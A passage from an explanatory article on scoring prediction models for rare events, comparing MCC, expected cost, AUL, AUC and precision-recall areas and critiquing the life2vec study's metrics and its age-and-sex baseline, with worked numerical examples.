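The usual way to choose a cut-off is to try many of them on people who took no part in the training:

1. Score everyone in a validation set that has the same prevalence as the population where the model will be used.
2. Sort these people from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, and at each score count the true and false positives that a cut-off there would produce.
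4. Calculate MCC, or whichever measure suits the purpose, for each cut-off and keep the best one.
5. Apply that cut-off, unchanged, to the test set.

Choosing the cut-off on the test set would make the model look better than it is, because the highest of many values is partly due to luck. The table shows five cut-offs for an invented validation set of 1,000 people, 40 of whom died.

| People flagged | Deaths among them | Recall | Precision | MCC |
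|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 13% | 50% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 12 | 30% | 40% | 0.32 |
| 60 | 18 | 45% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 120 | 24 | 60% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 300 | 34 | 85% | 11% | 0.24 |

As the cut-off drops, MCC rises to a peak at 60 people flagged and then falls. Between 30 and 120 people flagged, recall doubles from 30% to 60% while MCC stays between 0.30 and 0.34, so MCC gives only weak grounds for choosing among very different policies.

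Chance can also affect which cut-off has the highest MCC. If one of the 18 people who died among the 60 flagged had survived, and one more unflagged person had died instead, the MCC at that cut-off would have been 0.31, and the cut-off that flags 30 people would have had the highest MCC. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn in *Never Mind the Metrics* that even a large test set can leave much uncertainty about a rare class, because the uncertainty depends on the number of cases in that class. This is much less of a problem for a validation set with thousands of deaths, such as life2vec's.

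*SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) tries to avoid the cut-off by replacing the counts in the confusion table with probabilities. A person with a predicted risk of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a flagged person and 0.7 of an unflagged one. If the probabilities are accurate, the result equals the Brier skill score, which measures how much closer the predicted probabilities are to the outcomes than a constant prediction of the prevalence would be.

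Canay tested the method on 18 imbalanced prediction tasks, dividing the data in 12 ways for each. He used every measure to rank the same candidate models on the validation data. Rankings by SoftMCC were the most consistent across divisions, significantly more so than rankings by MCC at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. But the models that SoftMCC selected did no better on test data. The study gives more reason to distrust comparisons at an untuned cut-off than to switch to SoftMCC. The method also needs realistic probabilities, so scores from balanced training would have to be converted first.

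### The case for MCC

The best-known advocates of MCC are Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who compared it with accuracy and F1 in 2020. They concluded, as Opitz quotes them, that it "should be preferred (...) by all scientific communities". The main argument is that MCC uses all four counts, so a model cannot get a high score by doing well on only some of them. Another way of writing the formula makes this visible:

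MCC = √(a × b × c × d) − √((1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d))

Here a is recall, b is the share of survivors whom the model does not flag, c is precision, and d is the share of unflagged people who survive. In the example of 1,000 people these are 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.98, and MCC is 0.326 − 0.024 = 0.30. The low precision lowers the score. Accuracy for the same table is 0.89 and balanced accuracy is 0.75, but a reader could not infer from either figure that four flags in five are false alarms.

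Reviewers still recommend MCC on these grounds. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as particularly informative for imbalanced data because it avoids the overly optimistic results that accuracy can give. MCC also has some experimental support. Holzmann and Klar cite a 2025 study by de la Cruz Huayanay and colleagues in which MCC was among the measures that did well at distinguishing correctly specified models from misspecified ones.

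The argument for preferring MCC because it uses all four counts is weaker for very rare events, because the shares b and d are then close to 1 for almost any model that flags few people, and MCC is close to √(precision × recall). MCC is still a much better summary than accuracy, but its main advantage over F1 is its fixed zero point.

### Dependence on prevalence and on the flagged share

Supporters of MCC acknowledge that it depends on prevalence. Lovell and colleagues point out that Chicco and co-authors advised in 2021 against relying on it when the prevalence in the data is unrepresentative or when comparing classifiers on different datasets. Both warnings apply to life2vec, whose test sample may have had too many deaths and whose two tasks have different prevalences. Lovell and colleagues also looked into the common statement that MCC is a balanced measure even when classes differ greatly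 in size. Zhu disputed this statement in 2020, and its wording seems to come from Wikipedia editors rather than the scientists who promote MCC.

For a single model on a representative test set, MCC's dependence on prevalence is useful, because the precision users will get also depends on prevalence. If the test set is not representative, readers can use the recall and false positive rate to recalculate MCC at the right prevalence, as in the mortality figures above, but they cannot do this if a study reports only MCC.

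Ferrer objects to the other part of the formula, the flagged share. If two models have the same difference between recall and false positive rate, the one whose flagged share is further from one half gets the higher MCC. On 500 positives and 500 negatives, a model with 125 errors of each kind has an MCC of 0.50. A model with 250 errors that are all missed positives, or all false alarms, has an MCC of 0.58. Ferrer sees no reason to prefer either of these models to the first, since how often a model makes a particular prediction is neither good nor bad in itself.

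The second of the two differences that make up MCC gives a partial answer. The model without false alarms has a precision of 100%, and a third of the people it does not flag are positives, so the difference is 67 percentage points. For the model with even errors, it is 50 points (75% minus 25%). The predictions of the model without false alarms are therefore more informative to someone who sees only the flags. Whether that is useful depends on what the flags are for, and MCC cannot be adjusted for this.

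### Can an extra error raise the score?

Opitz shows that MCC can rise when a model makes additional errors, which would be a serious defect in any score, but this can happen only with three or more classes. Suppose a model predicts whether people will stay where they are, move within the country or emigrate. Of 100 people, 90 stay, 5 move and 5 emigrate, and the model predicts "stay" for all of them, so its MCC is 0. If we add a person who emigrates but for whom the model wrongly predicts a move within the country, the version of MCC for several classes rises to 0.13. A second error of the same kind raises it to 0.18. The coefficient rises because the model correctly distinguishes these people from those who stay, even though it predicts the wrong kind of move.

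Such partial credit does not arise with only two classes. Differentiating the formula with respect to FP shows that adding a false positive while the other three counts stay fixed never raises MCC, and the same holds for a false negative. The objection therefore does not affect scores for mortality or emigration as yes-or-no outcomes.

### Recall when the event is very rare

Choosing the cut-off by MCC can leave most positives undetected. Holzmann and Klar simulated 100,000 people in two groups with normally distributed characteristics, fitted a logistic regression, and found the cut-off with the highest MCC. They then made the positive group rarer without changing its characteristics.

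| Prevalence | Highest MCC | Real risk at that cut-off | Recall with MCC | Recall with robust MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 43% | 77% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 36% | 58% | 72% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| 2.5% | 0.42 | 24% | 40% | 73% |
| 1% | 0.32 | 17% | 32% | 70% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the cut-off with the highest MCC misses more than two thirds of the positives, although they are no harder to distinguish from the negatives than before. F1 has the same weakness more severely. In Holzmann and Klar's theoretical examples, the best ratio for F1 grows without limit as the event gets rarer, while the one for MCC levels off, though often at a high value.

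Their remedy, the robust MCC in the last column, adds a constant d to the variances in the formula:

robust MCC = √((d + π(1 − π)) / (d + θ(1 − θ))) × (TPR − FPR)

With d = 0 this is the ordinary MCC, and as d grows it approaches Peirce's score, which does not depend on prevalence. The table uses d = 0.1. With life2vec's rebuilt rates, this version would fall from 0.49 to 0.42 as prevalence drops from 7.6% to 1.5%, while the ordinary MCC would fall from 0.41 to 0.21.

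The higher recall comes with more false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, the rates in the simulation imply a precision of about 35% for the cut-off chosen by MCC and 9% for the one chosen by robust MCC. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the best policy is to flag everyone whose real risk is above 1 / (1 + k). The MCC cut-off of 17% is therefore right for someone who considers a missed case about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the robust MCC cut-off of 2.5% for someone who considers it 39 times as bad. At a prevalence of 30%, the MCC cut-off corresponds to a k of only 1.3.

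With any fixed k, the best cut-off in this simulation also misses a larger share of the positives as the event gets rarer, because stronger evidence is needed to lift a person's risk above 1 / (1 + k). Falling recall is therefore not a fault in itself. The problem with MCC is that the k implied by its cut-off changes with the data and nobody has chosen it. The constant d in the robust version changes the implied k without making it any more explicit.

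### Stating the stakes: expected cost

Ferrer's alternative is to choose k openly and calculate the expected cost, which is the average harm per person with a false alarm as the unit:

expected cost = π × k × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Flagging nobody has an expected cost of πk per person, and flagging everyone has an expected cost of 1 − π. The normalized expected cost is the model's expected cost divided by the smaller of these two. It is 0 when the model makes no errors and above 1 when the model has a higher expected cost than the better of the two constant rules. The next table gives the normalized expected cost for the five cut-offs in the invented validation set.

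| People flagged | MCC | Cost, k = 3 | Cost, k = 10 | Cost, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.32 | **0.85** | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 60 | **0.34** | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 120 | 0.30 | 1.20 | **0.64** | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.24 | 2.37 | 0.82 | **0.48** |

The best cut-off, in bold, moves from 30 people flagged to 300 as missed deaths are treated as more serious. The cut-off with the highest MCC is the best of the five only if k is between 4 and 9. With k = 3, flagging 120 people is worse than flagging nobody, even though flagging 120 gives an MCC of 0.30, well above zero.

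Expected cost requires someone to choose k, and people may disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed death. Researchers who publish a general-purpose model may not know how it will be used, but they can report the expected cost for several values of k and let users choose among them. MCC also weights false alarms against missed deaths, and people don't argue about its weights only because they are hidden in the formula.

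Expected cost also makes it easy to correct for an unrepresentative test sample. Ferrer recommends setting π, which is a separate term in the formula, to the prevalence expected in practice and taking the recall and false positive rate from the test. With k = 10 and the rates reconstructed for life2vec on mortality, the normalized cost is 0.45 at a prevalence of 7.6% but 1.09 at 1.5%. At 1.5%, flagging nobody would therefore do slightly less harm than using life2vec at its published cut-off. Life2vec would do less harm only if a missed death were more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

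Ferrer treats a normalized cost above 1 as a sign that the decision rule needs fixing. For a yes-or-no prediction, that means moving the cut-off. With k = 10, the right cut-off is a real risk of 1 / 11, or about 9%. At a prevalence of 1.5%, this corresponds to a score of about 0.87 after balanced training. Under the normal curves used earlier, life2vec would then flag about 3% of the population and find about 39% of the deaths, and its normalized cost would fall to about 0.77.

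## The area under the lift curve

The area under the lift curve (AUL) is a model's recall averaged over every possible share of people flagged, from none to all. Unlike accuracy, F1, MCC and expected cost, it doesn't require a cut-off. Ranking people at random gives an AUL of about 0.5.

### Drawing the curve

1. Sort the people from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Flag them one at a time from the top. After each one, note the flagged share (θ) and the recall.
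3. Plot recall on the vertical axis against the flagged share on the horizontal axis, and join the points with straight lines.
4. Measure the area under the line.

Take ten people, two of whom die, and suppose the model ranks those two second and fourth.

| People flagged | Flagged share | Recall | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 0.025 |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 0.050 |
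| 4 | 40% | 100% | 0.075 |
| 5 to 10 | 50% to 100% | 100% | 0.600 |

Each strip is 0.1 wide, and its height is the average of the recall at its two edges. The areas add up to an AUL of 0.75.

A quicker way to calculate AUL is to average the contributions of the positives, where a positive at rank r among n people contributes 1 − (r − 0.5) / n. Here the contributions are 0.85 and 0.65, which again gives 0.75. If the two people who died had ranked first and second, AUL would be 0.90, and if they had ranked in the last two places, it would be 0.10.

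### Another plot with the same name

*Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the lift curve this way, and the life2vec team took the measure from that paper. Many other texts call this plot a cumulative gains curve. In those texts, "lift" means precision divided by prevalence, and the lift curve plots that ratio against the flagged share. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, uses "lift" in this second sense when it reports "lift over the base rate".

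The two plots contain the same information, because precision / π = recall / θ. With two of the ten people flagged, precision is 50% and prevalence is 20%, so the lift is 2.5, and recall divided by the flagged share is also 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. But the areas under the plots differ. For a random order, lift is about 1 at every flagged share, so the area under the plot of lift is about 1, while AUL is about 0.5.

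### How AUL relates to AUC

The area under the ROC curve, AUC, is better known. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and AUC is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a positive and a negative. The person ranked second scores higher than seven of the eight survivors and the person ranked fourth scores higher than six, so AUC is 13 / 16 = 0.8125.

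AUL follows from AUC and the prevalence:

1. The flagged share is θ = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate.
2. AUL adds up recall over small steps in θ. By the first line, each step in θ is π times the step in recall plus 1 − π times the step in the false positive rate.
3. Adding up recall over steps in recall itself, from 0 to 1, gives 1/2. Adding up recall over steps in the false positive rate gives AUC.
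4. Therefore

AUL = (1 − π) × AUC + π / 2

For the ten people, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8125 + 0.1 = 0.75, as before. Jiang and colleagues write the same relation as AUC − AUL = π × (AUC − 0.5) and credit it to a 2011 textbook by Tufféry.

A random order has an AUC of 0.5 and, by the formula, an AUL of 0.5 at any prevalence. A perfect order has an AUC of 1 but an AUL of only 1 − π/2, because even a perfect model has to flag a fraction π of the people to find all the positives. This maximum is 0.98 at a prevalence of 4% and 0.75 at a prevalence of 50%.

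AUL and AUC always rank models in the same order on a single test set, because AUL rises linearly with AUC. The two rankings may differ when models are compared across test sets with different prevalences. A model with an AUC of 0.87 has an AUL of 0.685 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.842 at 7.6% and 0.866 at 1%. AUL rises towards AUC as the event gets rarer, whereas MCC falls.

### What an AUL of 0.845 means

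*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes AUL as the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, which is the meaning of AUC. Its preprint takes this reading from a 2020 paper by Huang, Wang, Li and Jiang.

AUL is the probability that a random positive outranks a random member of the whole tested population, including the positives. In the ten-person example, pairing each of the two positives with all ten people, themselves included, gives 20 pairs. A self-pairing counts as half a win. The positive ranked second outranks eight people and scores 8.5, and the one ranked fourth outranks six and scores 6.5, so AUL is 15 / 20 = 0.75. The formula can be read the same way. The random member is a negative with probability 1 − π, in which case the positive outranks them with probability AUC. With probability π the random member is a positive, possibly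 the same one, and the chance of a win is one half.

For a rare event the mistake is small, but it makes the models look slightly weaker than they are. To convert a published AUL, we can turn the formula round:

AUC = (AUL − π/2) / (1 − π)

The supplement doesn't report prevalence, so the conversions below assume prevalences of 7.6% for mortality and 2.7% for emigration, calculated earlier from the random guess's F1. For life2vec on mortality, the conversion is (0.845 − 0.038) / 0.924 = 0.873.

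| Task and predictor | AUL (published) | AUC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mortality** | | |
| life2vec | 0.845 | 0.87 |
| Recurrent network | 0.834 | 0.86 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.822 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.735 | 0.75 |
| Life tables | 0.650 | 0.66 |
| **Emigration** | | |
| life2vec | 0.802 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent network | 0.786 | 0.79 |

The assumed prevalence makes little difference to the AUC. If only 1.5% of the tested people died, the AUC would be 0.85 for life2vec and 0.65 for the life tables. So life2vec ranks a random person who died above a random survivor 86 times in 100, give or take one, and a model that uses only age and sex does so about 66 times in 100.

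The published AULs also provide a check on the confusion tables rebuilt earlier, because the rebuilding did not use them. The two normal curves fitted to life2vec's rebuilt recall and false positive rate imply an AUL of 0.855 for mortality and 0.800 for emigration, compared with 0.845 and 0.802 in the supplement.

Life2vec's AUC of 0.87 is higher than its balanced accuracy of 0.788 because the scores contain more information than the flags. If we kept only "flagged" and "not flagged", the ROC curve would be two straight lines meeting at one point, and the area under it would equal the balanced accuracy.

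### Ties

The majority-class baseline gives everyone the same score, so its AUL should be exactly 0.5. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* reports 0.497 for mortality and 0.504 for emigration. The software probably put people with equal scores in an arbitrary order, such as their order in the file, and treated that order as the baseline's ranking. The random guess has the same AUL as the majority class on both tasks, so the same arbitrary order may have produced the values for both baselines.

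The deviations are about as large as chance would produce. Randomly shuffling 100,000 people, 7,600 of whom died, gives AULs with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. With 2,740 emigrants, the standard deviation is about 0.005.

The correct way to handle ties is to flag all tied people at once and draw a straight line across the group. If the top four of the ten people have the same score and include both deaths, the line runs from zero to a recall of 100% at a flagged share of 40%, and AUL is 0.80. Ordering the group arbitrarily could give an AUL anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and 0.80 is the average over all possible orders.

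Ties distort the AUL only when the order of the test file is related to the outcome. If a researcher puts the people who died at the top of the file and the survivors below them, a program that keeps the file order will give the majority-class baseline a perfect AUL. A model based on age and sex is also vulnerable because it has few distinct scores. With age in whole years from 35 to 64, there are only 60 combinations of age and sex, so in a test set of about 345,000 people, nearly 6,000 share each score on average. A quick test is to shuffle the file and recalculate the AUL. If it changes by more than chance would explain, the program is mishandling ties.

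### Similar areas for very different predictions

Life2vec's AUL is only slightly lower for emigration than for mortality, although its MCC is less than half as high (0.168 against 0.413). Part of the gap in MCC comes from the lower prevalence of emigration, which has little effect on AUL. Readers cannot infer from the two AULs that the rebuilt precision is 32% for deaths and 7% for emigration. Converting AUL to AUC widens the difference between the tasks from 0.04 to 0.06, because the lower prevalence had raised the AUL for emigration.

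AUL also varies less than MCC between models tested on the same task and the same people. A version of life2vec trained only on labour records, without health records, had an AUL of 0.809, against 0.845 for the full model, and a C-MCC of 0.319, against 0.413. Its C-MCC was 23% lower, but its AUL's margin over 0.5 was only 10% smaller (0.309 / 0.345 = 0.90).

AUL has another limitation, even when every test has the same prevalence. It weights every part of the ranking equally, although the model's users may act only on the top. The top 5% of the list covers 5% of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.05 to the area. The next table compares two invented models on 1,000 people, 40 of whom die. Model A is from the cut-off example in the previous section.

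| People flagged | Deaths found by model A | Deaths found by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 12 | 4 |
| 60 | 18 | 10 |
| 120 | 24 | 22 |
| 300 | 34 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| **AUL** | **0.826** | **0.826** |

A clinic that can see only 30 people would reach 12 of the people who will die if it used model A, and 4 if it used model B. Model B makes up the lost area by finding two more deaths than model A among the first 300 people, where each extra death adds area over a long stretch of the axis.

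### Recall among the top-ranked

If the number of people to flag is known in advance, the simplest remedy is to read the lift curve at that point. *Beyond Churn* argues for this in banking, where staff review only as many high-risk clients as they have time for. It reports precision in the top 1%, recall (which it calls capture) in the top 5%, and lift.

Recall at a fixed flagged share needs to be compared with its maximum, which is θ/π when the flagged share θ is smaller than the prevalence π. At a prevalence of 7.6%, a perfect model that flags 1% of people would find only 13% of the deaths.

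The life2vec supplement does not report recall at fixed shares, so the following figures are rough estimates from the same two normal curves as before, at the rebuilt prevalences. The curves reproduce the published AULs well, but that is only weak evidence that they are accurate at the extreme top of the ranking.

| People flagged | Event | Recall | Highest possible recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
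| Top 1% | Death | 11% | 13% | 84% |
| Top 1% | Emigration | 11% | 36% | 31% |
| Top 5% | Death | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Top 5% | Emigration | 31% | 100% | 17% |

On these estimates, recall in the top 5% is similar for the two tasks, but precision is more than three times as high for deaths, so both are worth reporting. Recall and precision also depend on prevalence. If 1.5% of the people died rather than 7.6%, recall in the top 5% would rise to about 49%, because there would be fewer deaths to find, and precision would fall to about 15%.

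### The precision-recall curve

When nobody knows how many people will be flagged, a precision-recall curve shows the trade-off by plotting precision against recall at every cut-off. The usual summary is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive. Among the ten people, the positives rank second and fourth, where precision is 1/2 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.5. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores about the prevalence, so the score expected by chance varies between datasets.

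*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that we can't join the points on this curve with straight lines, because the values in between may not be achievable. Model A has a precision of 50% and a recall of 12.5% when it flags 10 people, and a precision of 4% and a recall of 100% when it flags everyone. Suppose we know only these two points and aim for a recall halfway between them, 56%, by flagging the same 10 people and a random half of the other 990. We would expect 22.5 deaths among the 505 people flagged, which is a precision of 4.5%, whereas a straight line between the two points would give 27%.

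If the deaths are spread evenly between the cut-offs in the table, the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.27 for model A and 0.14 for model B, whereas their AUL is the same.

### The dispute over the two areas

Many researchers conclude that AUC is misleading for rare events and that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* repeats the usual argument that the false positive rate divides the false alarms by a very large number of negatives, so it stays low even when there are many false alarms. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, is an extreme case. With 471 negatives for every positive, a false positive rate of 1% means 4.7 false alarms per positive. Even with a recall of 90%, precision would be only 16% (0.9 / 5.61), compared with 99% if there were equal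 numbers of positives and negatives.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical area under the ROC curve was the same at every imbalance, but its area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In one example, the same recall and false positive rate gave a precision of 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the prevalence from the precision-recall area, or dividing the area by the prevalence, did not remove the effect of imbalance, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

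So rarity does not inflate AUC. A model can have a high AUC and low precision at any cut-off of interest because AUC contains no information about prevalence. A reader who knows the prevalence can calculate the precision at any point on the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues trace the belief that rarity inflates AUC to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. For users who care about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%, and can be rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0.5. With a limit of 10%, the rescaled value is 0.70 for model A and 0.60 for model B.

 

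McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly where the two areas differ. Set the cut-off at the score of each positive in turn, and average over the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / θ)

Dividing by the flagged share θ gives the same false positive rate ten times as much weight when 1% of people are flagged as when 10% are. For example, among the ten people, a survivor ranks just above each of the two who died. Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.81 to 0.875 and AUL from 0.75 to 0.80. Average precision rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if we swap the higher-ranked pair, but only to 0.58 if we swap the lower-ranked one.

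This extra weight on the top of the ranking can favour some groups over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ranking most improved either the AUC or the precision-recall area. Choosing by AUC improved both groups' rankings about equally. Choosing by the precision-recall area mainly helped the group with the higher prevalence, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the other group's ranking. The effect was weaker in four real datasets, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences. Deaths are much more common at 60 than at 40, so a mortality model chosen by the precision-recall area might improve mostly for older people.

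McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for this claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

They base their advice on the intended use, not on how rare the event is. They recommend AUC for comparing models when the harm from errors is unknown, when missed cases are especially harmful, or when several groups must benefit fairly. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly drug tests. For a similar purpose, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUC because the share of false alarms among flagged cases must be controlled. It instead averages the highest recall achievable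 under each limit on that share.

The Wolff-Parkinson-White study selects models by average precision, because screening uses the top of the ranked list, and reports AUC as a summary that does not depend on prevalence. It also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalences. That warning would apply to life2vec, whose mortality sample may contain too many deaths. Such a sample would raise average precision and MCC, lower AUL slightly, and leave AUC unchanged.

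## Building and scoring a life-table baseline

Age and sex alone predict death fairly well. A life-table baseline uses only these two facts, so a mortality model has to beat it to show that its other data add anything. The majority-class baseline is much easier to beat, because it ignores all differences between people. A life-table baseline's score depends heavily on the range of ages in the test, and also on how carefully the researchers fit it.

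### From a life table to a four-year risk

A life table lists, for each age and sex, the probability that a person who reaches that birthday will die before the next one. Statistical offices estimate these probabilities from the number of deaths at each age and the number of people of that age. If q₁ to q₄ are the probabilities for four successive years of age, then

four-year risk = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)

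The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 men aged 60. The yearly probabilities are invented, but similar in size to those in official tables for rich countries.

| Age | Probability of dying within the year | Still alive at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.80% | 992.0 |
| 61 | 0.88% | 983.3 |
| 62 | 0.97% | 973.7 |
| 63 | 1.07% | 963.3 |

A man of 60 therefore has a four-year risk of 3.67%. Adding the four probabilities gives 3.72%, which is slightly too high because it counts men who have already died as still at risk.

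On any given date, men whose age is 60 in whole years are on average about 60 and a half, so the average of the risks at 60 and 61 fits them better than the risk at 60 alone. The table should come from years before the prediction starts. For predictions from 1 January 2016, a table based on deaths in 2016 to 2019 would use deaths that had not yet happened.

Adding up the four-year death risks of everyone in a test set gives the expected number of deaths. For life2vec, this sum would show how far the reconstructed prevalence of 7.6% is from the normal death rate for people of the same ages.

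### What life2vec calls "life tables"

The baseline that *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* calls "actuarial life tables" is the age-and-sex regression, not an official table. Official tables for ages 35 to 64 contain 60 probabilities, while the regression has three parameters, presumably a constant, a weight for age and a weight for sex.

A well-fitted logistic regression with three parameters, including a single weight for age, should rank people in nearly the same order as an official life table. The Gompertz law, a standard description of human mortality, states that death rates rise roughly exponentially with age. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages* (2023) applies it from about age 50. The regression has almost the same form, because it multiplies the odds of death by a constant factor for each extra year of age.

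An official life table gives probabilities of death, but the regression was trained on balanced data, so its scores are not probabilities of death. The regression also had to learn from the training data what a statistical office has already estimated from the whole population.

### How the age range limits the score

Age can't help to predict who will die if everyone in a test is the same age, but ranking people by age alone gets most comparisons right if the test includes both 20-year-olds and 90-year-olds. We can calculate the effect of the age range for a simple population in which ages are spread evenly over L years and the death rate rises by about 10.5% (a factor of e^0.1) with each year of age, doubling about every seven years.

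1. Suppose a person who dies is a years older than the youngest people in the test. Deaths are rare, so the survivors' ages are also spread almost evenly, and this person is older than a share a / L of them.
2. The number of deaths at each age is proportional to e^(0.1a), so most deaths occur near the top of the range.
3. The AUC from age alone is the average of a / L over all the deaths:

AUC = 1 / (1 − e^(−0.1L)) − 1 / (0.1L)

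| Range of ages (L) | AUC from age alone |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.54 |
| 10 years | 0.58 |
| 30 years | 0.72 |
| 50 years | 0.81 |
| 70 years | 0.86 |
| 100 years | 0.90 |

Adding sex to the baseline improves its predictions only slightly. If men die at 1.5 or 1.6 times the rate of women of the same age, including sex raises the AUC for a 30-year range from 0.72 to about 0.73.

The highest AUC for mortality may therefore come from the study with the widest age range. Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) predicted death within a year for the whole population of Finland. Their deep-learning model, which used thousands of health and socioeconomic variables, had an AUC of 0.944, compared with about 0.87 for life2vec. But a baseline using only age and sex had an AUC of 0.897 in Finland, compared with about 0.66 for life2vec's baseline.

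We can compare the gains by the share of pairs that each predictor ranks in the wrong order. In Finland, the full model reduced this share from 10.3% to 5.6%, a cut of 46%. Life2vec reduced it from about 34% to 13%, a cut of 62%. If life2vec's baseline had reached the AUC of 0.73 expected for its age range, the cut would have been 53%, much closer to the Finnish one. This comparison is rough because the periods and populations differ, but it shows that the AUCs alone give a poor idea of what each model adds.

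Studies of people of nearly the same age show how well other information predicts death when age cannot help. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* used 82 predictors, including diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, for 9,718 people in Hong Kong. The best model had an AUC of 0.707 for death within a year, lower than age alone would reach in a general population aged 35 to 65. Age could hardly separate the people in this study, so the lower AUC does not mean that medical records are less informative than age.

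Predicting length of life within one generation is harder still. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, Breen and Seltzer (2026) predicted age at death from social and demographic characteristics. Their best method explained 1.3% of the variation, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. According to their N-IUSSP summary, *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, all the people were men born in 1910, so differences in year of birth could not improve the predictions.

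### Why life2vec's baseline may be too weak

Life2vec's age-and-sex baseline has an AUC of 0.66, where the simple calculation gives 0.73. There are several possible reasons:

- The death rate may rise more slowly below age 50, where the Gompertz law fits less well. To bring the AUC from age down to 0.66, however, the rate would have to double only every ten years over the whole range.
- The "semi-random" choice of 100,000 test people may have made age less informative, for example by drawing similar numbers of deaths from each age group.
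- The regression may not have learned the right weights.

The scores at the cut-off of 0.5 suggest the last of these. In the simple population, a cut-off at average risk flags everyone over about 53, or about 40% of people. This finds 72% of the deaths and gives a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with the published 0.555.

The usual reconstruction gives the flagged share, θ. A balanced accuracy of 0.555 means that recall exceeds the false positive rate by 0.110. With a C-MCC of 0.059 and a prevalence of 7.6%, θ(1 − θ) = 0.0703 × (0.110 / 0.059)² = 0.244, so θ is 42% or 58%. The implied F1 is 0.160 at 42% and 0.158 at 58%. The published F1 is 0.161, which slightly favors 42%, but because the published scores are rounded, θ could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

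So the baseline flagged about the right number of people at this cut-off, but they were largely the wrong people. The low score also doesn't fit the baseline's AUC. If the real risk rose steadily with the baseline's score, a gap of 0.110 with about half the people flagged would limit the AUC to about 0.61.

The published scores are all consistent with a regression that gave sex so much more weight than age that it ranked every man above every woman, and used age only to rank people of the same sex. A cut-off near the middle would then flag the men, who made up 50.1% of the mortality sample (1,153,443 / 2,301,993). The next table gives the scores of such a baseline if men die at 1.5 times the rate of women, a ratio chosen to match the balanced accuracy.

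| Score | Published | If the baseline flagged all men |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| C-MCC | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| F1 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| AUC (converted from AUL) | 0.66 | 0.66 |

This is a conjecture, since other errors might produce similar scores. It could have happened if age entered the regression on an unsuitable scale, or if training stopped before the weight for age had grown large enough. The three fitted weights would show whether the conjecture is right, but the supplement doesn't include them.

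### Fitting and tuning baselines fairly

A better cut-off would raise the baseline's MCC, but a better fit would raise it more. If the scores of people who died and people who survived followed two normal curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.66, the highest possible MCC would be about 0.13, with a quarter of the people flagged. Flagging 42% would still give 0.12, twice the published 0.059, so most of the shortfall does not come from the cut-off.

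In the simple population, flagging everyone over about 53 would give an MCC of 0.18 at the rebuilt prevalence, higher than the 0.149 the study reports for a logistic regression on event counts. With this baseline, Life2vec's score of 0.413 would be more than twice the baseline score instead of seven times.

Researchers should therefore give every baseline the same tuning as the model. For an age-and-sex regression, this takes little work:

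1. Fit it on the same people as the model, and continue until the weights stop changing.
2. Compare the weights with known facts. Each extra year of age should raise the odds of death by roughly 10%, and being a man should count for about as much as being four or five years older.
3. Choose its cut-off on the validation data by the measure used for the model.
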